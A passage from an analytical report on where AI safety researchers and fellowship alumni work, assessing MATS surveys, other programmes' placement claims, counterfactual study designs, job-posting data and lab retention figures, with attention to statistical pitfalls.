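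If 80 per cent of alumni are in safety and the ratio is 8 to 1, about 10 per cent are in capabilities, or some 45 of the 446, though MATS does not state this figure. That is seven times the corrected share from the 2024 survey, and more than twice the 4.1 per cent that includes the late replies. The 80 per cent and the ratio may refer to different dates or definitions, so the 10 per cent is only a rough inference. Such a jump would be expected if MATS had looked up people who never answered the survey, but it could also mean that later cohorts moved into capabilities more often, or that earlier alumni did so over time.

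MATS has not published a full report on its newer survey, which 123 alumni from cohorts up to 8.1 answered in the third quarter of 2025. If MATS sent the survey to all of the 446 fellows it later advertised, the response rate was about 28 per cent. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a working analysis made for a redesign of the programme's selection process, uses 106 of the replies. It describes them as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and so treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

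This survey did ask about types of employer, so it should be the best source on how alumni divide between labs and independent organisations, but its employer columns cannot be right as they stand. Across all cohorts, about 101 of the 106 people are marked as working at an AI safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 would have to be at both. The table puts 100 per cent of the 18 people from cohort 8.1 at frontier labs and 94 per cent at safety organisations. The takeaways on the same page give a much lower share at AI safety nonprofits and firms, 50 to 80 per cent or more depending on the cohort.

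An error in coding the answers seems the most likely explanation, though alumni may also have been able to tick several employers, or may have ticked labs because they collaborated with them. Whatever the cause, the table does not show that four in five recent alumni work at labs. When a reader criticised MATS's evidence in 2026, Kidd cited the 2024 survey and said an updated impact analysis was under way.

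### What other programmes publish

Other programmes publish less. In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no ties to the field audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, using AI tools to find their claims and checking each figure against the programme's own pages. The 17 included ARENA, which teaches technical skills; the research programmes LASR Labs, ERA, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp; and the Astra and Anthropic fellowships. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, and only two published caveats about their methods next to their headline figure.

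The auditor found that the highest figures tended to appear in the least formal documents. LASR Labs gave its 90 per cent figure in recruitment posts and had published no retrospective or impact report. MATS and ARENA, which had published reports, gave lower figures and discussed the figures' limitations. Some organisations gave different placement rates on different pages, which the auditor attributed to updates made at different times.

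The table compares the MATS figures with two claims from other programmes. BlueDot Impact runs courses rather than a research fellowship, but its claim shows that a percentage means little without a definition.

| Source | Cohort | Response | Time since programme | Reported outcomes | Labs separate from nonprofits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | First four cohorts, about 157 people | 72 (46%) | Roughly six months to over two years | 49% alignment or control, 29% independent research, 1.4% capabilities | No |
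| MATS extension follow-up, 2024 | 36 people | 18 (50%) | About five months | 33% independent research, 22% PhD, 6% technical safety organisations, 17% without work | Partly |
| MATS alumni survey, 2025 | Cohorts 1.0 to 8.1 | 123 (about 28% if all 446 fellows received it) | Mixed | No reliable split by employer | Overlapping categories |
| MATS recruitment post | 446 fellows | Not given | Mixed | About 80% in AI safety or security, about 10% founders | No |
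| LASR Labs recruitment posts | Cohorts of 12 to 16 people | Not given | Not given | 90% "gone on to work" in AI safety or security | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Course graduates | Not given | Within six months | 25% in "impactful roles" | No |

Readers cannot use the percentages in the table to rank the programmes. LASR counts anyone who has ever worked in the field, MATS, in its recruitment post, counts those who work in it now, and BlueDot does not define "impactful". The programmes also admit people at different stages. A fellowship that accepts mostly people with published safety research will have a higher placement rate than a course for beginners, even if neither affects anyone's career.

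Programmes can make a simple improvement to their reports by recording what people were doing when they started. The organisers of an introductory AI safety course reviewed the application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles of the 342 people they had offered places. They estimated that 18 of them, or 5 per cent, were already working on AI safety. They later checked the same people's profiles, websites and blog posts and sent out a survey. A starting figure lets readers separate people who entered the field from those already in it, but it does not show how many would have entered without the course.

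The audit did not cover GovAI, IAPS and Pivotal, which train people mainly in AI policy and governance. Clay's dataset does include their alumni, and it uses the same method for all nine fellowships it covers.

### Would they have joined the field anyway?

The audit was mostly about the problem of measuring a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what its alumni did and what they would have done without it. According to the auditor, none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with people who did not take part, such as rejected applicants. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect had asked participants to judge it themselves.

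MATS reported that 78 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey thought a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Because the figure combines the two answers, it does not show how many respondents chose "probably". Respondents also cannot easily know what they would have done without the programme, and those who enjoyed it may well overstate its effect. Some individual cases are still convincing. A founder of Apollo Research told MATS that the organisation would not exist without the programme, and a founder has better grounds for such a statement than most alumni do.

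The auditor also pointed to MATS's finding that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. In the auditor's view, people that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so the programme might be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it changes their careers. This worry is reasonable, but the figure is not strong evidence for it. Respondents valued mentors and other fellows most, and they may have been willing to work unpaid because they could not get those elsewhere.

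Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, so it does not expect to be the deciding factor in every job they get. He argued that the best of them would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since a fellowship pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time offer from somewhere like METR or the UK AI Security Institute. In the survey, 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. This is some evidence of acceleration, though it again relies on participants' own estimates.

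Kidd also questioned whether independent evaluations are better by default. According to him, Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has not released them. He thought that few outside evaluators would know enough about AI safety to judge which outcomes matter. Other commenters found this unpersuasive. A funder choosing between grants has a different job from an evaluator measuring an effect, and outsiders cannot check an unpublished analysis. Kidd later agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by the programme or its funder.

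ML4Good, which runs short training camps, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. ML4Good reported the response rate, tried to extrapolate to alumni who had not answered, and said it had settled on its outcome measures before the survey. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned to try one with its next cohort.

A programme's effect on the field also depends on whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If a fellowship helps someone get a job at METR, but METR would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, the programme has changed who holds the job without adding a researcher to the field. The auditor found nothing on this published by any of the 17. The closest example came from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which was not one of the 17. It noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not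 otherwise been considering the candidate.

This matters for movement between sectors as well as for growth. A programme that sends 30 graduates to labs may not change the number of safety researchers there if each lab has a fixed number of openings. A single graduate may add to the total by joining a new nonprofit that cannot find anyone else suitable.

### Comparing accepted applicants with near-misses

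The auditor proposed using rejected applicants who came close to getting in as a comparison group. Selective fellowships score their applicants and reject most of them, so programmes already have these people on file. If applicants just above and just below the cut-off are alike in ability and motivation, a later difference between their careers is probably due to the programme. In the formal version, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot a later outcome against the application score and look for a sudden jump at the cut-off.

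The suggested outcome was whether someone worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. An analyst could mostly establish this from public profiles, so the study would not depend on applicants answering a survey from a programme that had rejected them. Programmes would need a legal basis for using old applications this way, such as new consent from the applicants.

MATS has enough applicants to compare its fellows' careers with those of a similar group, most obviously the people on its waiting list. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an overview of working analyses, reports about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 cohort. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, around 120 received offers and some 63 more were waitlisted. Kidd has also written that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very capable researchers or engineers.

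Differences between candidates near the admission cutoff may be fairly small. *MATS fellow selection* reports that in three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test that predicted admission had almost no relationship with those ratings. Mentors rated only admitted fellows, so these results cannot show how well the process separates them from rejected applicants in general.

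The design would not fit MATS perfectly, because mentors rank the applicants to their own research streams and there is no single cutoff score for admission. An analyst could instead compare the last people offered places in each stream with the first people on its waiting list. Some waitlisted applicants may get a place later, when someone else declines or when they reapply the following year. The analyst would have to keep them in their original group, which would make the programme's effect look smaller. If both groups compete for the same jobs, the comparison would also tend to overstate the effect. When a fellow gets a post that would otherwise have gone to someone on the waiting list, the accepted group has one more success and the waitlisted group has one fewer, although the number of people in the field is unchanged.

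The small sample is another limitation. With 63 people in each group and about 70 per cent of them working in the field, a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of around 23 percentage points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people. The auditor therefore suggested pooling several programmes, which would give an average effect but less information about any one of them.

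A near-miss comparison also measures a programme's effect on marginal applicants. ML4Good objected that it runs its camps mostly for the best few participants, who may account for most of the impact and have no equivalents among the applicants it rejects. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points can be true. A funder could use the result to help decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would need other evidence to decide whether the programme should exist.

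Several commenters wanted an experiment instead, with a programme choosing at random among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, that weaker selection would waste the best mentors' time, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. The auditor pointed out that the near-miss design avoids these problems because it uses decisions programmes have already made.

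For the question of direction, the comparison would be worth most if it recorded employers as well as whether people stayed in the field. An invented example shows why:

| Invented figures, 18 months later | Accepted | Near-misses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety teams | 20 | 8 | +12 |
| Independent organisations | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Outside the field | 12 | 24 | −12 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | |

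The accepted group and the applicants who narrowly missed a place joined independent organisations in equal numbers, and the programme's whole effect was to supply labs with 12 more people. An ordinary placement report would show only that 80 per cent of the accepted group work in AI safety, and that more of them work at independent organisations than at labs. Those figures might please a funder who wanted to strengthen outside oversight.

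In the discussion of the audit, Kidd also raised the idea of a database tracking the careers of everyone working in AI safety. Kairos, another organisation that runs talent programmes, is building Talent Commons, a database for sharing information about programme participants and job applicants with their consent. If Talent Commons recorded rejected applicants and later job changes, it could provide the comparison group and the data on moves between sectors that placement reports leave out.

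## Surveys, interviews and job postings

A survey of the whole field could include the many AI safety researchers who started before the fellowships existed or came in by another route. It could also collect people's reasons for taking one job and turning down another, which staff lists and career profiles don't record. So far, though, the people who survey AI safety researchers have mostly asked for their opinions. They ask about employers as background, if at all, and don't report the number of moves between sectors among their main findings.

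### Surveys of working researchers

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the views and personalities of alignment researchers. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports which technical research specialists thought most deserved more money. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports what researchers in AI safety and ethics thought of research with human participants.

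| Survey | Recruitment | Respondents | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Post on the online forum LessWrong | About 125 | List of organisations, without numbers of people |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 invitations, mainly to authors of key papers | 53, of whom 43 gave personal details | About half academic, one in government, most others in industry or nonprofits |
| Bo and colleagues | Mainly attendees of one conference | 93 | 66 academic, 18 nonprofit, 7 industry, 2 government |

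The sector shares mostly reflect where the surveyors looked for people. Academics are 71 per cent of respondents in the 2026 survey but 17 per cent of FTEs on McAleese's lists. Bo and colleagues recruited at a conference that attracts many academics, and they included ethicists and social scientists whom McAleese would mostly have left out. The survey's "industry" category covers the whole private sector, so it does not separate labs from independent firms.

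O'Brien and colleagues got answers from about 10 per cent of the people they invited. The survey was anonymous, and they could not rule out that some invitees had forwarded it to others. Even if the 43 people who gave personal details were a random sample, a share of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With a single government respondent, the survey can't be used to draw conclusions about government staff as a group.

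Respondents to the LessWrong survey included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, METR and Redwood Research. Nobody named Google DeepMind or a government body as their employer, though respondents could leave the question blank. AE Studio, which ran the survey, promised to give charities $40 for each eligible respondent. The donations it lists total $3,720, enough for 93 people, so perhaps a quarter of the 125 respondents were not eligible. About 60 per cent of the sample had been involved in alignment for less than two years, so they had had little time to change jobs within the field.

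Surveyors could get data on movement by adding one question about where each person worked a year or two earlier. They would need a much larger sample to learn which direction is more common. If one in ten of the 93 people in the 2026 survey had moved between a lab and an independent organisation in the past year, there would be about nine movers. Even if moves in the two directions were equally common, a split of six to three or wider would occur by chance about half the time.

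### Motives, intentions and refused offers

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, has asked more directly about careers. In autumn 2020, it surveyed about 200 people by invitation, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-run future. A similar survey in 2023 had 329 respondents, including lab employees, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

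*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by one of the funder's staff, gives some of the 2023 results. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without being shown any options. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, and 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. Only 3 per cent named Redwood Research, and 2 per cent named MATS.

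These answers mostly explain how people entered the field, not why they later changed employer. The funder found respondents partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and people answering a funder's survey may well think of programmes it funds. The post acknowledges both problems. It does not split the results by employer, so they don't show whether people at labs and nonprofits had different reasons for working there.

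The post also includes several hand-picked career histories. Neel Nanda did internships at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in a single year, then joined Anthropic, and now works at Google DeepMind. Before the internships, Nanda had nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. Gabriel Wu worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and joined OpenAI after several people argued for it. A career profile might list all these employers but would not include the Jane Street offer or the people who persuaded Wu.

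Retention is hard to interpret without data on refused offers. Two nonprofits might each lose nobody to a lab in a given year, one because its staff turned down generous offers and the other because no lab wanted to hire them. The second might lose half its staff as soon as a lab started recruiting in its area. An analyst would have to ask the staff about the offers they had received to distinguish the two cases.

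Stated career plans are less reliable. MATS found no clear case of someone in its 2024 extension cohort who planned to join a frontier lab and then did. People may also give a more flattering reason for a move than their main one, especially if the move came with a large pay rise.

Researchers' attitudes are some indirect evidence of who would consider a lab job. Berg and colleagues found that most respondents did not see capabilities and alignment research as mutually exclusive, but expected other alignment researchers to see them that way. Objections to working near capabilities research may therefore be less common than people in the field assume. However, a researcher who thinks the two are compatible could still refuse to work for OpenAI.

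Surveys also collect impressions of where people go. One of the 59 AI safety leaders who answered a survey before a February 2026 summit commented that most fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". The respondent may have seen many such moves but gave no figures.

### The people surveys miss

People who have left the field rarely appear in these samples. Someone who now works on capabilities is less likely to read LessWrong or attend a safety conference, and Bo and colleagues accepted only people who said they were doing relevant research.

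Surveys of current safety researchers make retention look better than it is because they miss people who have left the field. Suppose 100 people worked at independent organisations two years ago, and 60 are still there, 20 have moved to lab safety teams and 20 have left the field. Such a survey could reach only 80 of them. It would show retention in the independent sector as 75 per cent instead of 60, and it would record no exits from the field.

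Surveying the same people repeatedly helps only if they keep answering. Many safety researchers entered the field through the effective altruism movement, whose members were surveyed in 2022 and 2024. Of the roughly 3,200 respondents from 2022 who could have been tracked, about 77 per cent were missing from the later survey. The organisers noted that these people might have left the movement, skipped the survey or given a different email address. Even better matching would have revealed little about AI safety careers, because the survey asked about broad career strategies such as research or earning money to donate.

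Researchers can find people who have left AI labs if they look for them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes interviews with seven research scientists at frontier labs and four who had left one. The interviews covered the automation of AI research, not careers, and people who leave a lab may well stay in AI safety. But the same approach, with the same promise of anonymity, would work for a study of why people leave.

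### Whom employers will hire

In late 2025, MATS Research carried out 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviewees said they could not find enough senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Employers therefore looked for people who could set their own research direction and needed little supervision. When hiring, they most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew.

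If these accounts are typical, established researchers can move between sectors much more easily than newcomers can enter any of them. When a nonprofit's research lead leaves for a lab, the nonprofit may also have to stop hiring the juniors that person would have supervised. Because employers rely on recommendations, people probably tend to move to places where former colleagues already work.

The interviews suggest that some moves are easier in one direction than the other. Labs separate safety research from the engineering work of building safety measures into products. They fill the engineering jobs largely from their own staff, because the work requires experience with large production systems and cannot be studied outside a lab. A nonprofit researcher would find it hard to get such a job. An engineer leaving a lab for a safety organisation has an easier time, because these organisations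 also want people who can work in a large codebase.

MATS Research presents these findings as impressions from interviews, and it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. It also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a good way to identify talent. Job adverts offer some independent support for its findings. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. About four (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title.

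Seniority gained in other industries does not seem to be enough to enter the field, though. Two rounds of interviews in 2026 covered how experienced professionals from other industries try to move into AI safety. The second round included 18 of these professionals and 7 organisation leaders or talent practitioners. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role, yet interviewees described other jobs that stayed open for months. Some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. One candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

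Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events or programmes a candidate had attended. Outsiders are unlikely to do well on these questions, so more vacancies probably go to people already in the field. If so, filling a job at one organisation often creates a vacancy at another.

Seven of the professionals felt they could no longer keep trying, and five were focusing on their own projects. A failure rate can't be calculated from these numbers because most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' first article about hiring problems, and the interviewers did not separate those who had found work from those still looking.

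The evidence conflicts on whether government experience helps people move into AI safety. Employers told MATS Research that governance candidates most needed policy knowledge and direct government experience. But a reader of the entrant interviews who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. The employers may have had policy jobs in mind, while the reader was describing general conversations about changing careers.

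### What job postings show

The most detailed data on demand come from the job board run by 80,000 Hours. An analyst went through 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026, using the board's tags for the main skills each job required. The postings came from 540 organisations. The analyst sorted 1,700 of the postings by employer type, using four categories, and left the rest, many of them from small companies, unclassified.

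| Employer | Postings | Tagged as needing research skills | Other common skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 239 (37%) | Information security (49%), software engineering (39%) |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 (47%) | Policy (30%), outreach (21%) |
| Public institutions | 386 | 186 (48%) | Policy (55%), software engineering (24%) |
| Universities | 229 | 196 (86%) | Policy (22%), information security (20%) |

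The labs posted far more jobs than any other group, but all four groups advertised similar numbers of research jobs. They may not have hired similar numbers of researchers, because 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good, and many senior jobs never appear on a public board. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for 215 of the 386 public-sector postings.

The tags are more useful for showing which sectors compete for the same people. About 21 per cent of the UK institute's postings had tags for both research and software engineering, compared with 17 per cent at labs and 10 per cent at nonprofits. A researcher who is also a strong engineer therefore seems well suited to either a lab or the institute.

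A job posting is evidence that an employer wants to hire, but possibly no one has changed jobs yet. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn that one posting for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none. It is also unclear whether the employer is growing, replacing someone who left, or advertising again after failing to find anyone.

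McAleese guessed that the UK institute had 75 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, but the institute posted nearly three times that many jobs. Some of the extra postings may have been for replacements, which would point to high turnover. Others may have been repeat adverts or support jobs that McAleese did not count. His guess may also have been too low.

Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI in March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. As with Olson's staffing share, research can fall as a share of openings while the number of research jobs grows. The research category also includes capabilities work, so safety roles are not counted separately.

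To trace researchers' moves between sectors, an analyst with a complete record of vacancies and hires would still have to identify who got each job and find out where they had worked before.

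## Career data drawn from public profiles and author affiliations

Career profiles and the affiliations on research papers can show who took a job and where they had worked before. Clay has used LinkedIn profiles to study former AI safety fellows. Firms that analyse hiring data have published larger studies of the frontier labs, but those cover all kinds of engineers and researchers.

### The steps of a profile study

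A poor choice of whose careers to look up can determine what an analyst finds. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, has a table of 105 job transitions by 80 people. It records 17 arrivals at Anthropic and no departures, although some staff are known to have left, including Benton, who went to METR. Treating the table as a count of flows would therefore wrongly suggest that no one leaves Anthropic.

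A table of career moves will undercount departures if its compiler starts with people in prominent jobs and works out how they got there. Suppose Anthropic hires 30 safety researchers and 6 of them later leave. Someone who works backwards from the current team will find 24 arrivals and no departures. An analyst can avoid this by starting with a group fixed in the past, such as everyone on a lab's archived team page for January 2024, because that group includes people who later left.

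The next step is to collect career histories by reading profiles or buying the data. Some people have no profile, and others take months to add a new job or never give an end date for the old one. Contracts can also make the dates unclear. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to noncompete clauses of 6 to 12 months, during which they drew a normal salary but had no work. A researcher in that position might list DeepMind as their employer for a year after they stopped working there.

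The analyst then sorts employers into sectors. Most errors at this stage involve large companies, because a profile that says only "Google" or "Meta" doesn't show whether the person works on AI. Reorganisations can also look like career moves. When Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in 2023, a Brain researcher who updated their profile would have appeared to change employer despite keeping the same job.

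Deciding whether each role is safety work is harder still. Some labs give researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", which could cover anything from interpretability to pretraining. AI Watch, an older hand-built database of people and organisations in AI safety, has a field for how each position relates to safety, but for most positions the value is "unknown". An analyst who guesses instead will have a complete dataset, but with an unknown number of mistakes.

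A written definition of who counts lets two people classify the same profiles and see how often they disagree. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a written definition to study the wider AI workforce. Its *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* first defined the jobs to count as those that require specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, then applied that definition to US job postings and profiles. A study of safety researchers would need a similar rule for people who do safety work part of the time.

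Finally, the analyst counts the transitions. This requires more rules, such as whether an internship counts as a job and how to treat someone with two employers. Coding mistakes also distort this count more than a headcount. Suppose 25 people in a group of 500 change sector during a year. If the analyst puts 2 per cent of people in the wrong sector at the start of the year and another 2 per cent at the end, about 19 of the 475 who stayed put will look like movers. Over 40 per cent of the recorded moves would then be false.

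### Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni

Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants in nine fellowships. He published *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* on 2 January 2026, but his employment figures come from a project the previous summer, so they describe the field in mid-2025.

His most reliable results are on movement between fellowships, which people list by name on their profiles. He found that 72 people (11.1 per cent) did another fellowship after the one that put them in the dataset, and 80 (12.4 per cent) had done one before. Since 139 people did at least one other fellowship, 13 must have done one both before and after. ERA had the highest share of fellows who went on to another programme, at 20.2 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for MATS.

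Clay thought it inefficient that so many people did a second fellowship, but several readers disagreed. One argued that a fellowship pays for a career change, which might take some people three months and others six. The 11.1 per cent figure for second fellowships is probably too low, because the dataset includes people who were still in their fellowship and hadn't yet had a chance to do another. Clay also warned that people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn.

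Some of Clay's detailed counts look inconsistent. He found nine direct links between GovAI and IAPS, two governance fellowships, but only 4 of the 12 IAPS fellows in the dataset had done any other fellowship. He may have filed most of the people who did both under GovAI. This makes little difference to the overall figure of 11.1 per cent but makes the figures for small programmes unreliable.

Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. In reply to a reader's question, he added that about 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at a frontier lab but not on its safety teams.

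Eighty per cent of the 647 alumni is about 518 people, so a majority at nonprofits means at least 260. That leaves at most 258 for lab safety teams, universities, government and for-profit safety firms. Clay gave no separate figure for lab safety teams, so their share of the alumni could be anywhere from almost none to 40 per cent. If none of the 30 people in other lab roles counted as working in AI safety, labs employed between 4.5 and 44 per cent of the alumni in total.

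The same assumption gives a rough idea of where people go when they leave the field. About 129 alumni were not working in AI safety, so the 30 at frontier labs would be a little under a quarter of them. Some of the 30 may not have been doing capabilities work, since labs also employ lawyers, salespeople and policy staff.

"Nonprofit" also differs from "independent safety organisation" because it excludes for-profit firms such as Goodfire and may include think tanks, funders and the fellowship programmes themselves. Many of the alumni were never going to be technical researchers, as about 30 per cent of the entries come from GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which mainly prepare people for policy and governance. Their graduates may be more likely than machine learning researchers to work at a nonprofit, regardless of what the labs offer.

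Clay said he produced the 80 per cent figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. When a reader who was surprised by the high share asked for his definition, he replied that he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He was somewhat reassured by MATS's similar figure for its own alumni, but both figures would be too high if people who leave the field are harder to find.

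Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimated that they were between a third and a half of all alumni. He had 218 profiles for MATS, which claimed 446 alumni. One reader suggested that some of the missing alumni might have left AI safety and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing, while others might have become senior enough to remove it, perhaps to get fewer messages from strangers. The reader thought the first explanation more likely.

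If the missing alumni stayed in the field at half the rate of those Clay found, between 53 and 60 per cent of all alumni would still be working in AI safety. The number who had left would be at least double that implied by the 80 per cent figure.

Clay's figure also combines current fellows with people who finished years earlier, so it doesn't give retention after one, two or three years. Clay listed two open questions that could be answered with the dataset: how retention changes over those years, and which fellowships send the most people to particular labs. He shares the raw data on request, and someone with access could work out both from the job dates and employers in the profiles.

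### Retention and poaching at the frontier labs

The most widely quoted figures on staff movement at frontier labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It runs a platform called Beacon that tracks more than 650 million people, and it uses the data to help the companies it invests in recruit staff. In its *State of Tech Talent Report*, published in May 2025, SignalFire gave these retention rates:

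| Company | Still employed there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire described Anthropic's 80 per cent retention figure as the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gave the hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023. In Nolan's report, however, the figure applied to employees "hired over the last two years". A fast-growing company would reach 80 per cent much more easily under that definition, because people who joined last month would count as retained.

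By SignalFire's definition, the figures cover people who joined Anthropic when it was small and before competition for staff was most intense. The two-point gap with DeepMind is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was better at keeping people. In a group of 200 hires, that gap would be four people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) similarly noted, about a later SignalFire report, that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too new for their retention to be assessed easily. SignalFire left the new AI labs out of that report's three- and four-year retention figures.

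The data come from self-reported LinkedIn profiles, and SignalFire warns that employment dates may be wrong or incomplete. People who leave a job don't always update their profile straight away, so the true retention rates may be somewhat lower.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in AI safety is that these figures cover whole companies. SignalFire (2026) found that recruiters and other human resources staff, finance staff and lawyers made up nearly 17 per cent of the workforce at six frontier labs. Safety staff were only about 3.4 per cent of employees at the four labs in Olson's count. If the two-year retention rate for safety staff were 50 per cent instead of 80 at a company with that share, the company-wide figure would be only one percentage point lower.

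Turnover may also depend on the type of job. At twelve large technology companies, SignalFire found attrition of about 9 per cent among engineers and about 13 per cent among salespeople and designers. Safety researchers might stay longer than their colleagues because they believe in the work, or leave sooner because they disagree with how the company does it. SignalFire's data can't separate these possibilities. Its June 2026 report doesn't update its 2025 retention figures for the labs.

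### Why a ratio of 8 to 1 can mislead

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The firm did not publish the number of people behind either ratio, or say whether it had adjusted for the size of the companies. That adjustment can change the result a great deal, as an invented example shows:

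| Invented figures | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 2,000 | 500 |
| Staff who leave for the other lab | 80 | 10 |
| Share of staff who leave for the other lab | 4% | 2% |

Eight people move from Lab A to Lab B for every one who moves the other way, but Lab A has four times as many staff who could leave. An employee of Lab A is therefore only twice as likely to switch as an employee of Lab B, so the 8 to 1 ratio is a badly misleading measure of how much more attractive Lab B is.

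Readers could also make the reverse mistake and take a ratio of rates for a ratio of people. If the rates differed by 8 to 1, the numbers of people would differ by 32 to 1 for labs of these sizes. SignalFire's phrase "8 times more likely" sounds like a comparison of rates, but it could also be used loosely to compare numbers of people.

Even a well-defined ratio doesn't give the size of the net flow. A ratio of 8 to 1 could mean that 8 people moved one way and 1 the other, or that 800 moved one way and 100 the other. Moves between OpenAI and Anthropic also don't change the balance between labs and independent organisations, because both companies are frontier labs.

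### Newer data on researchers at ten companies

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that shared its analysis with Fortune. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. The analysis excludes sales, legal and other non-technical staff, so the people it covers are more like safety researchers than those in SignalFire's data. It also excludes managers, so it would miss the head of a safety team who left to found a nonprofit.

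Zeki's main measure is how many people a company hires for each one who leaves. At DeepMind, this ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

A company can have a high ratio because few people leave or because it is hiring very fast. Nolan reports that since 2022 research and engineering staff had grown by an average of 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. Together with the 2025 ratios, these growth rates imply that about 7 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 21 per cent of OpenAI's left in a year, relative to headcount at the start of the year. These estimates are rough because they combine average growth over several years with ratios for 2025 alone. SignalFire's two-year retention rates imply annual losses of about 11 per cent at Anthropic and 18 per cent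 at OpenAI, so both sources suggest that OpenAI loses staff roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

The sources agree less well on hiring. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing people. Zeki's ratio for Meta is similar, at 3, but its ratio for Anthropic is at least seven times higher than SignalFire's. SignalFire counted engineers over a slightly different period, while Zeki also included research scientists. Those differences seem too small to explain the gap, and it is unclear which figure is more accurate without the underlying data.

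Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, citing their 19.2 per cent share of leavers and 15.6 per cent share of joiners over twelve months. Those percentages don't show a net loss. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left. Their share of the staff may have fallen, but their number probably rose. The same error would be easy to make with safety researchers at any lab that is growing quickly.

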